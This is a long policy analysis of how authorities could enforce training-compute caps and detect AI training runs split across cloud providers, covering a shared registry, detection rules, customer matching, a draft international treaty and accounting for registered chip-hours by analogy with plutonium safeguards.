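For most of the run the shortage wouldn't matter, since there would be plenty left to reserve. Near the end it could be expensive. Suppose 6.05×10^24 FLOP remain, and providers A and C each reserve a week's work, leaving nothing for B. After one day, a power failure shuts down A's cluster. A still holds 4.15×10^24 FLOP, enough to run B's chips for eight days, but B has to wait six days for A's reservation to expire. B's 15,000 accelerators sit idle for a total of 2.2 million accelerator-hours, which costs the developer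 $4.3 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

The registry could reduce this problem by asking A to return the compute it hasn't used. In the phone standard, the server can at any time tell the network to report what it has used and request a new slice. If the registry did this when B's request failed, A would report one day's use, and B could start within minutes. But A would have to be reachable, and its chips would have to be idle or stop before the registry released any compute.

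Shorter slices would also help. With hourly slices, the three providers would tie up only 0.06% of the cap at a time. They would send about 5,200 requests over the 72 days, compared with 31 for weekly slices, which is still very little work for a registry. However, a provider with an hourly slice has to stop within an hour of losing its connection. The registry could therefore grant weekly slices at first, when stranded compute does no harm, and shorten them as the balance runs down.

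Phone networks also let several services share one pool of credit, which avoids splitting it into many small reservations. The server gives each service a multiplier, so a minute of calls and a megabyte of data reduce the pool by different amounts. A provider with several kinds of chip could do the same, counting each H100-hour as 3.2 A100-hours. But the pool exists within one customer session, so it wouldn't let A and B share a reservation.

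When a training run spans all three providers, the chips at A and C may also be unable to continue without B's. Elmroth and colleagues describe ten linked jobs at different centres, nine of which start and then waste computing time waiting for the tenth, which can't run because the project has too little quota left. They suggest obtaining all ten holds before any job begins. If the developer in the example made one joint request for all three providers, the registry could divide the remaining 6.05×10^24 FLOP in proportion to their chips. All three could then run for about four days and nine hours and stop at the same time.

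## Detecting one training run split across providers

A registry can divide a developer's remaining compute allowance among three providers only if each one reports the compute it supplies. A developer that wanted to exceed its cap could rent from one of them under another company's name, or from a fourth provider that reports nothing.

Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing work to avoid triggering a rule based on compute. The name comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers make several smaller deposits instead. Under the legal definition quoted in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, a customer can commit this offence "at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days" if the purpose is to avoid the report.

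Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider can fairly easily detect a training run spread over its own data centres, but would struggle to detect one spread over several companies. Banks are in much the same position with cash transactions. The federal rule *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to combine the transactions it knows about at all its own branches, but doesn't require it to check what the customer deposited at other banks.

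### Work in sequence and work in parallel

In sequential work, Provider A partly trains the model, then the developer copies it to Provider B, which continues the training. In parallel work, each provider trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the copies regularly exchange adjustments so that they stay nearly identical.

Sequential work is simpler because the training software hardly changes, but it takes longer. If the providers in the earlier licence example each did the same share of the work one after another, the run would take 217 days instead of 72. Sequential work also produces less network traffic to detect, since the developer moves the model between providers only twice.

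Splitting a run is often an ordinary engineering decision. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. They expect the practice to spread because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site for a frontier run.

A shared balance works equally well whether the providers run their parts of the training in turn or at the same time, because the amounts they deduct add up to the full 10^26 FLOP and the balance reaches zero. The developer could avoid a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP by dividing the work among providers, but this would not get around a shared cap unless some of the work was never deducted from the licence's balance.

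A developer may need only one provider to hide training compute above a licensed cap. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If regulators set a threshold slightly above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share of the next model's training below it, and few companies have enough chips to supply a share. This is a reasonable argument for a threshold, although it looks weaker now that Anthropic has kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 operations. It is of little help with a cap, because a developer that wanted to exceed a 10^26 FLOP licence by a quarter would have to hide only 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which Provider B could supply in 48 days.

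### Seferis and Fist's detection rule

The most detailed proposal for finding split runs comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They wrote it for reporting thresholds, but a licensing authority could use the same method to look for unlicensed training. It depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run a frontier training job.
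- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer codes instead of names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The time limit matters because Seferis and Fist want to make secret training so slow that the model is out of date when it is finished, rather than make it impossible. They consider a delay to three years or more "effectively safe".

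Seferis and Fist's method first sorts individual jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with set thresholds: the total number of operations, the rate of operations per second, and the bandwidth between the machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training". A job below all three counts as something else. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the threshold for a job's total operations at 10^24, because a developer could build a large run out of many smaller jobs.

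The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period:

1. It combines jobs that ran one after another.
2. It combines jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. It combines both kinds, in case the developer used a mixture.

A customer is due for an inspection if any of these combinations exceeds either the legal total or a rate at which a frontier model would take three to four years to train.

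A developer can add fake internet traffic to make training look like a service answering users. This wouldn't prevent the first alarm, because it doesn't reduce the operations that the training needs, so a job above the thresholds stays above them. Seferis and Fist argue from this that disguising a job wouldn't help, but a disguise could still mislead the inspector who has to establish what the job was. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that the whole defence fails if providers can't reliably recognise training on their own chips.

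### The three-provider example

Suppose that the developer in the example has no licence and declares nothing. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes exactly three years has an average rate of

10^26 ÷ (3 × 3.16×10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06×10^18 FLOP per second.

At 40% utilisation, each accelerator in the example performs 4×10^14 FLOP per second, so about 2,600 of them would reach this rate. The table shows what each provider would find.

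| Provider | FLOP in 72 days | FLOP per second | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0×10^25 | 8×10^18 | 145 days |
| B | 3.75×10^25 | 6×10^18 | 193 days |
| C | 1.25×10^25 | 2×10^18 | 579 days |
| All three | 10^26 | 1.6×10^19 | 72 days |

No provider reaches the legal total alone, but all exceed the rate threshold on the first day, even C with its 5,000 chips. This is why Heim and colleagues recommended recording the rate as well as the total.

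The rate test is especially good at detecting runs that are split sequentially. When only one provider is training at a time, it has to work fast enough for the run to finish in a useful period, so it can flag the run without knowing about the others. Parallel splits are harder to detect because nine providers could each stay just below the threshold and together finish the run in four months. Somebody has to combine their reports to catch this.

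The rule combines parallel jobs only if they exchange enough data. Seferis and Fist would estimate how much data a normal run exchanges by multiplying the model's size by the number of updates, and then set the threshold a few orders of magnitude lower. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte at two bytes per parameter. If training takes a million updates, copies of the model exchange about a million terabytes. Dividing this by 10,000 gives a threshold of 100 terabytes.

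Handing over a partly trained model transfers only a few terabytes, so traffic alone would not reveal that one job continued another. This is presumably why the rule combines a customer's successive jobs whether or not data passed between them. The rule would therefore also combine two unrelated projects that the same customer ran one after the other.

Seferis and Fist accept that their method would fail if developers learned to train copies of a model almost independently, exchanging hardly any data. They considered such training unproven at frontier scale.

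### An argument without a test

Seferis and Fist's paper argues that if the five assumptions hold, a developer can't split a large run without exceeding one of the thresholds. The argument is mostly sound, but the paper contains no experiment on either real or simulated provider records. The argument alone can't establish how often the rule would raise an alarm in practice or how many runs the rule would miss.

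The rule would also need more work before anyone could run it. As written, it requires checking every combination of a customer's jobs, and a customer with 40 jobs has about a trillion combinations. A programmer could find the largest total without checking them all, but the paper doesn't describe how.

The assumption about reporting has become less realistic. Seferis and Fist describe such reports as partly in place and treat Executive Order 14110 as current law, but that order is no longer in force, and the American reporting plan lapsed with it. They expect the main obstacle to be political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate, though they hope providers might share information voluntarily.

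The number of providers is also uncertain. Seferis and Fist count only companies that could run a whole frontier job, but smaller companies could take part if the work ran in parallel. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) extrapolates from smaller experiments and finds that very large training runs over ordinary internet links are feasible but less efficient. If so, the authorities would need reports from many more companies than the rule assumes.

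The time limit depends on how fast AI is improving. If chips, algorithms and budgets all grow quickly, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run later than to continue a slow one. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. With Rahman's figures for today, this gives about four and a half months. If strict regulation slowed all three, it could rise to two years. Regulation that succeeds in slowing AI would therefore also give a secret run more time, and Seferis and Fist's three-year margin would shrink.

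### False alarms

The low rate threshold makes the rule sensitive, but a customer can exceed it with only about 2,600 busy chips. A company using 3,000 chips to answer users' questions would qualify as "potentially training" and trigger an inspection by its rate alone, even if it had never trained a model.

The traffic threshold could also cause false alarms. A training set of 33 trillion tokens, stored as text at about four bytes per token, takes up roughly 130 terabytes. A developer that copied it once from Provider A to Provider B would exceed the 100-terabyte threshold without training a model across both providers.

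This problem would get worse as algorithms improve. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep up, a regulator would have to lower the rate threshold from 2,600 chips to about 900 after one year and 300 after two. Far more customers would then exceed it.

Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs. They assume that inspections won't cost too much because only a few companies can afford frontier training. That may be true of those companies, but the rule also covers large customers that do something else. A licensing scheme could at least exclude declared training from inspection, since the registry would already be counting it against the cap. Inspectors could then concentrate on large jobs that no licence covered.

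A low reporting threshold and high penalties for missing something can lead companies to file far more reports than investigators use. Banks filed about 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2025 financial year, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that two lawmakers who want higher thresholds cite a 2024 Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the cash reports.

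Unread reports can still be useful, because investigators may search them years later. In 2025, 88.6% of new criminal tax investigations concerned somebody who already appeared in at least one bank report, according to FinCEN. But only 11.7% of the investigations began with such a report. Compute reports might likewise be most useful after a whistleblower or an audit has identified a suspect.

A suspicious pattern doesn't prove intent. Under the examiners' manual, a bank that sees a customer deposit $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday should check the customer's history before assuming the deposits were split to avoid reporting. A developer may likewise use three cloud companies because no single one had enough chips available. Inspectors would need to ask for the contracts, the declared purpose of each job and the source of any partly trained model.

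### One developer with several names

Seferis and Fist's rule adds up work only within a single customer code. If the developer rents from A and B under its own name and from C through a subsidiary with a separate code, the rule doesn't combine C's work with the rest. The work under each code can still exceed the rate threshold, as the work at each of the three providers does in the example, but the inspector who visits the subsidiary may not know that its work is part of a larger run.

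For parallel work, a central body could detect a split run by ignoring customer codes and comparing traffic across every pair of large jobs. With 200 jobs there would be 19,900 pairs to check, which is easy for a computer. This wouldn't work for sequential jobs because, without customer codes, the rule would add together jobs from unrelated companies and soon flag the entire industry.

The authorities therefore need to know who owns each customer. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect the names of each customer's directors and beneficial owners. In 2023 they expected help from a new American law that would make companies report their owners to the government. But since March 2025, companies formed in the United States have been exempt from reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*. Cloud providers can still ask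 customers who owns them, but they have one fewer official source to check the answers against.

Checking customers is more manageable here than in banking because few of them are very large. Heim and colleagues suggest the deeper checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. Egan and Heim propose that a government team investigate some customers directly. A developer renting 5,000 accelerators at an assumed $2 an hour each pays about $240,000 a day, so a new company renting that many should attract attention if it has no products and no obvious source of money.

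### Finding work that no provider reports

Provider records can't show work at a provider that doesn't report it, but the providers that do report might notice signs of it. In a parallel run, B's machines would regularly exchange data with addresses outside B's network. Kryś and colleagues think monitoring the volume and destination of this traffic might reveal such a run, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information. They add that developers could probably mask the pattern, and that work on identifying customers and monitoring jobs isn't progressing fast enough.

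Other proposals look for the hardware, the money or the people involved:

| Measure | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registering smaller clusters | Leaves fewer chips outside the scheme | More sites to inspect and more intrusion |
| Tracking chips | Shows who owns the hardware and where it should be | Misses smuggled and older chips |
| Forensic accounting | Finds large payments for chips, power or cloud services | Works poorly against a government that hides its spending |
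| Rewards for whistleblowers | Reaches people who know what the chips are doing | Offers little protection to staff in a hostile state |
| Short-notice inspections | Can uncover evidence of the whole operation at one site | Needs a suspect site and permission to enter |
| Monitoring by internet companies | Might reveal regular exchanges between sites | A competent developer could disguise them |

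Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and inspections, and would register clusters by their memory as well as their speed, because memory limits the size of the model they can hold. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters. If that limit failed, governments could monitor smaller clusters, but tracking would be more difficult and intrusive. *The Closing Window* includes monitoring by internet companies as an option, though one that capable adversaries might defeat, while Rahman expects it to achieve very little. Rahman's pessimism seems justified, because most traffic is encrypted.

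Chip tracking could include location. A server at a known place would send a message that only that chip could answer correctly. If the reply arrived within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Rahman notes that current chips lack this mechanism and that manufacturers could not add it to many of them later. Even without locations, a list of chip owners would let officials compare the reported accelerator-hours with the number of chips each provider had.

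Whistleblowers become more useful as an operation grows, because more staff have to buy, install and maintain the machines. Rahman points to the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of any penalty that results. The Senate has passed a bill to create a similar programme for breaches of chip export controls. For a cap on rented compute, the most useful informants might be the cloud company's sales and billing staff, who would know if a large customer had asked them to leave out a licence number.

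Electricity records could help find unregistered clusters. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examined sites with as few as 16 H100s. Such a site would use about as much power as 20 American households, day and night, while most businesses use much less when they are closed. Parshall finds that a site with its own meter would almost always stand out. Grid data can't directly reveal a site that shares a larger customer's meter, so the authorities would need physical inspections. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the United States would need roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as its workplace-safety agency makes now.

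British Columbia offers a partial precedent. The power company BC Hydro compared the electricity entering local lines with the amount on customers' meters, and it cut theft by hidden cannabis farms by more than 80%. The stolen power created a gap between the two figures, but a computing site that paid its bills would leave no gap, so officials would have to recognise it from its steady use.

These searches make more sense for a ban on secret training than for a cap on known developers. A licensing authority could start by checking its licence holders' other cloud accounts, data centres and spending. A licence applies only to very large totals, so it requires much less control over computers than Mueller's objection supposes. Ansari reports Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Kryś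 and colleagues note that training over slower connections doesn't reduce how much compute a developer needs, so somebody still has to buy or rent the chips.

### Which government receives the report

If Provider A were in a country outside the scheme, the registry would record only the work at B and C. The balance would reach zero after 145 days instead of 72, and by then the developer would have used 2×10^26 FLOP, twice its cap. Developers would also have a reason to move their work to such a country, and its government might welcome the business.

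Heim and colleagues suggest making access to advanced chips conditional on joining. They compare this to how access to the American banking system depends on following international rules against money laundering. A body like the one that sets those rules could set common standards for compute providers and help governments share information. The approach would work only while the United States and its allies controlled the supply of the best chips, and it could damage their chip industry by driving buyers to other suppliers.

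Even countries inside the scheme would have to agree on who receives each report. Provider C might be an American company with a data centre in Japan and a French customer. All three governments could claim an interest in the report, and their laws might conflict. The United States, for example, passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to obtain data that American companies stored abroad.

Declared work is fairly simple to report because each licence has one home registry, and C can send that registry the licence number and the amount of compute used. Undeclared work has no licence number to identify the right registry. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal that providers report to an allied customer's own government, C would tell France about a French subsidiary. If the parent company's licence came from Canada, France would find no licence to count the compute against, and Canada wouldn't be told about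 the work. The registries would need to share an index of large customers and their owners, or be required to forward every report they couldn't match to a licence.

EU data-protection law protects people, not companies, so sharing a corporate customer's weekly compute total would raise fewer problems than sharing its owners' names, birth dates and home addresses. A registry could leave personal details with the provider and exchange only company numbers and amounts. Rules on business secrets and national security might still block the transfer. Egan and Heim add that American competition law may restrict sharing between rival providers, though a new statute could permit it.

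Law can stop this kind of cooperation even within one country, as happened in the Netherlands. Five Dutch banks created a joint company to look for unusual payments that no single bank could identify (Computer Weekly, *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*). Together the banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year. In 2024 they decided to wind the company down because they considered its model incompatible with a new EU anti-money-laundering law (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). A compute registry would handle far fewer records, mostly about companies, but it would probably need explicit legal permission from the start.

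The United States uses a narrower method, in which investigators who already suspect someone can ask banks, through the Treasury, whether they hold that person's accounts. In the 2025 financial year, their requests covered 6,883 subjects and produced 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. A licensing authority could send providers similar questions about a developer and its subsidiaries. This would avoid a permanent pool of customer data, but it works only after someone has named a suspect. American banks may also share information voluntarily, but little more than 1% of that year's suspicious-activity reports mentioned such sharing.

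### Matching customers without revealing them

Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. In one version, A and C each scramble their customers' company numbers with their own secret key, exchange the results, and scramble the list they receive with the same key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists has the same final code on each. A and C then compare the codes to find the customers they share.

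Replacing each company number with a fixed public code would be much less secure than using secret keys. So few companies rent thousands of accelerators that, without the keys, anyone could work out the code for each likely customer and look for it in the list.

A central body could use a similar method to match customers across all the providers and add up their compute, asking for names only when a combined total was suspicious. This would ease much of the commercial concern, because provider A wouldn't learn which companies had rented from provider C unless they were A's customers too. Scrambled details about a person can still count as personal data under EU law, so the method would reduce the legal difficulties but not remove them.

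The codes match only if both providers enter the same identifier. In the example, a subsidiary's company number at C would not match its parent's at A and B, and the combined total after 72 days would be 8.75×10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold. Providers could also submit codes for the parent company and the beneficial owners, which would produce a match if the subsidiary had named them truthfully. The method would find no match if the subsidiary named false owners, a reseller withheld its customers' names, or a provider submitted no list.

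## A draft treaty limit and the check against registered chips

Matching customer lists can't expose a provider that submits no list. But every provider needs chips, and governments could register the chips and account for what they do. The most detailed treaty text that limits training compute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies on this approach. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that such AI would probably wipe out humanity if developers built it with today's methods, published the draft in November 2025. No state has adopted it.

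### The limits and who would check them

The draft sets three limits on training. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, and how long the 40,000 accelerators in the earlier licence example would take.

| Limit | What happens above it | 16 H100s | 40,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 10 minutes |
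| 10^23 FLOP | No fine-tuning or other later training of an existing model | 73 days | 1.7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 2 years | 17 hours |

The agreement counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer would therefore gain nothing by switching to 8-bit numbers, whereas it would gain under a licence in TPP-hours. The definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, some of which the EU would exempt as research. It doesn't mention data that a model generates before the run.

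Governments would report each run above 10^22 FLOP, including runs by private companies, before it began. The report would go to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and would include the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

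The draft is less specific about who would measure the compute during a run. It requires continuous on-site checks of how operators use their chips. It lists possible methods, such as sensors, cameras, operators' declarations and reruns of declared work, but leaves the choice to the agency. If the agency couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This strict rule would give operators a good reason to make their chips easy to check.

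The limits apply to each run, and nobody keeps a running total for each developer. A developer could ask to train a hundred models with 9×10^23 FLOP each, for a total of 9×10^25, and every run would be within the limit, although the inspectors might refuse. The articles on definitions and training also don't specify whether successive rounds of fine-tuning count toward the same limit. If each round counts separately, a developer could fine-tune one model in ten rounds of 9×10^22 FLOP each, using nine times the 10^23 limit in total.

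The draft's hardware rules would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. An operator couldn't avoid this by splitting a cluster into smaller groups that still worked together. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would give the agency a register of these chips with their locations, types, numbers and, where available, serial numbers. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and get the agency's approval before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working until the agency had certified their destruction.

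### Why the limits are so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low, so they chose a figure below the compute used to train several models that were already public in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3×10^24 FLOP.

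The low limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could reach it without any monitoring. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A compute licence with a fixed cap would have the same problem, but few governments would be willing to ban such research.

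The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise between what would be safe and what inspectors could find. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own one. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

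The separate limit on later training deals with models that developers have already released. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using these models, but they might be able to prevent large modifications.

### Objections to the draft

The most obvious objection to the treaty limit is that no major government wants it. At 10^24 FLOP, it is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, suggests starting with domestic chip tracking and later adding advance notice of major training runs, before the two countries negotiate limits. Those early steps would help with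 a compute licence even if the countries never agreed on a ban.

Others may fear the power the agreement would give governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the monitoring, but argue that a private company with superintelligent AI would concentrate power far more. This argument depends on their forecast of what would happen without a treaty. It also does little to reassure other countries, because the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs the agreement, and each would have a veto.

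A third problem is that the chips would still exist. A government that broke the agreement openly could pass the training limit in less than a day with the example's 40,000 accelerators. Scher and colleagues considered a proposal to destroy the world's AI chips, which would force a cheating state to rebuild the industry first. They decided against it because people would lose too many benefits from existing AI.

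A false reading under this treaty could also contribute to a war, whereas under a domestic licence it might stop a training run for a week. According to MIRI, members could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks.

### Checking declarations instead of approving runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes ways to check compliance with many possible rules, without choosing a particular limit. Inspectors would have to establish that declared work happened as described, that known data centres did no other significant work, and that no large data centre went undeclared. They could check declared training by rerunning random segments on their own secure machines to see whether the results roughly matched. Other methods would use the chips' security features, devices that record network traffic,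 power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and spying, and a cheating state would have to defeat several methods at once.

The paper's methods are designed to detect work that takes thousands of chips several months. At 40% utilisation, a thousand of the example's accelerators would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, which is below that scale. The methods are better suited to a licence of 10^26 FLOP.

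One of the paper's methods compares the hours that chips were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

explained hours = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × expected utilisation).

Suppose the developer in the licence example truthfully declares 10^26 FLOP. Its chips were active for 69 million hours at 40% utilisation. If the inspectors expect 50%, they will accept only 56 million hours, and the honest developer will have to explain the other 14 million. If they expect 40% but the developer has secretly achieved 50%, it can finish the declared work in 56 million hours and use the remaining hours for another 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The paper suggests that inspectors assume a high but achievable utilisation and help less efficient developers reach it. This might work between allies, but rivals may not want to teach each other to train more efficiently.

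The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a simpler system that would rely on cloud providers. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and the provider would confirm the notification before supplying the chips. The brief notes that this could become a licensing system. Such a system would control who may begin a run, but someone would still have to count the compute the run uses.

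### The balance for registered chips

A register gives inspectors a total that reports of use should match. Over any period,

registered chips × hours = training + other reported use + idle time + unexplained hours.

The table applies this to a fleet of four million H100-equivalents over the 72 days of the example run. The division between uses is invented.

| Item | Million accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
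| Registered capacity | 6,912 |
| Reported training | 2,000 |
| Other reported use | 3,900 |
| Idle or under repair | 943 |
| Unexplained | 69 |

The unexplained hours are only 1% of the total, but they are enough for the entire 10^26 FLOP run. They could equally come from late reports, chips in transit or different definitions of "idle".

The balance is more reliable in hours than in FLOP because it doesn't depend on each job's utilisation and number format. The registry would only have to use the same conversion rates between chip types on both sides.

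The balance can reveal missing hours but not false descriptions of how hours were used. If a provider reported secret training as answering users' questions, the balance would show no unexplained hours. Inspectors would therefore still need to check samples of the work itself. Power readings could at least confirm the reported idle time.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar balance for decades. A plant's expected plutonium stock is the opening stock plus recorded receipts, minus recorded removals. The operator then measures the actual stock, and the difference is called material unaccounted for. In Hansard (1994), a British minister says this difference often reflects measurement error and isn't normally evidence of a real loss or gain. The published figures show an apparent gain of 9.1 kg of plutonium in 1984–85 and an apparent loss of 1.5 kg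 in 1987–88. The gain was presumably an error, because reprocessing only separates plutonium from used fuel and can't create any.

Inspectors have to decide how large a difference matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. A thief or a government could take that much at once or in small amounts over months.

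At a large plant, ordinary measurement error can be many times larger than 8 kg. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, discusses Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Eight kilograms is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through it annually, while the usual measurement error was about 1%. The smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect is

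3.29 × relative error × amount processed.

The factor of 3.29 allows for both false alarms and missed losses. If errors follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 1.645 times the typical error goes off by mistake 5% of the time. A real loss must be twice that threshold, or 3.29 times the typical error, to trigger the alarm 95% of the time. With about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and an error of 1%, that loss is roughly 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that significant diversions might go undetected in large plants.

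More frequent measurements would reduce the amount processed between checks, but some errors build up over time. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator's instruments could measure these deposits only to within about 15%, so inspectors couldn't rule out that 8 kg had left the plant. The operator eventually shut the plant down and spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

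Investigators can also become used to unexplained differences. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reports that in 2005 Britain's Atomic Energy Authority described nearly 66 pounds (30 kg) of missing plutonium at the Sellafield site as within international standards. Later that year the public learned that a pipe at one of the site's plants had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman reports that the accounting staff were the first to notice a problem, but only eight months after the leak began.

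### The same error in a fleet of chips

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which has no serial numbers and can stick to the inside of pipes. But inspectors can't recover missing chip-hours the way the Tokai operator recovered its plutonium powder.

If the balance for the four-million-chip fleet has a typical error of 1%, the nuclear formula gives a detectable loss of 3.29%. That equals about 132,000 chips running full-time, which could perform 3.3×10^26 FLOP in 72 days. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore usually go unnoticed.

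Four million is probably far too low for the end of 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites estimates of about half a million H100s shipped in 2023 and 1.5–2 million in 2024, not counting other chips. Sales have since grown, and newer chips are several times faster, so tens of millions of H100-equivalents seems more likely. The table uses two assumed totals in that range.

| Fleet in H100-equivalents | Chips that a 1% error represents | Error needed to detect 40,000 chips reliably |
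|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 40,000 | 0.30% |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 0.06% |
| 40 million | 400,000 | 0.03% |

MIRI's limit would be much harder to check this way. At 40% utilisation, even the four-million-chip fleet could perform 1.2×10^28 FLOP in the 90 days between updates of the register. A banned run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.008% of that, whereas 8 kg is about 0.1% of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium. This is presumably why the draft relies on inspectors at each facility and would require chips they can't verify to be switched off.

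Inspectors could improve their odds of detection by balancing each data centre separately. Suppose the four million chips are in 100 data centres of 40,000, each with an independent error of 1%. A single site could then hide the use of about 1,300 chips. Across all sites, the random errors would partly cancel, so the typical total error would be 4,000 chips instead of 40,000. Inspectors could expect to detect the use of 13,000 hidden chips, even if the state had spread them evenly. As with a single power meter, this works only for random errors. If every operator used the same faulty definition of idle time, the error would remain 1% for the whole fleet.

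Separate checks would also produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about five of the 100 honest sites would fail each time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. For a compute licence, each step would need a deadline, because the example run takes 72 days and a dispute like the one over Tokai could last years.

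### Chips missing from the register

The balance leaves out unregistered chips entirely. A government could hide 40,000 accelerators in a secret data centre, report all its other chips honestly and pass the test with no discrepancy. It could also split the cheating, using 20,000 unregistered chips and hiding the use of 20,000 registered ones within the balance's margin of error. Each check therefore needs a stricter limit than the total that inspectors want to detect.

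Production records allow a second check. The number of chips that factories have made, minus those that inspectors have seen destroyed, should equal the number in registers, small exempt clusters and transit. The MIRI draft would require chips to be tracked from the factory onwards, and production to stop wherever this wasn't possible. Tracking seems feasible for new chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan's political status complicates any treaty with China, but Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear sites.

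Existing chips are harder to track because owners have resold some and smuggled others. Officials would have to reconstruct the chips' history from sales records, customs files and interviews. A 1% error in the number of chips ever sold would matter as much as a 1% error in their use. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error in the count could leave 200,000 unaccounted for.

The exemption for small clusters creates another gap. Forty thousand H100s would fill 2,500 clusters of 16, none of which would have to be registered. The draft forbids owners to combine them for banned training, but inspectors would have to detect violations. Methods for training over slow connections would make detection harder, so the draft bans research into them.

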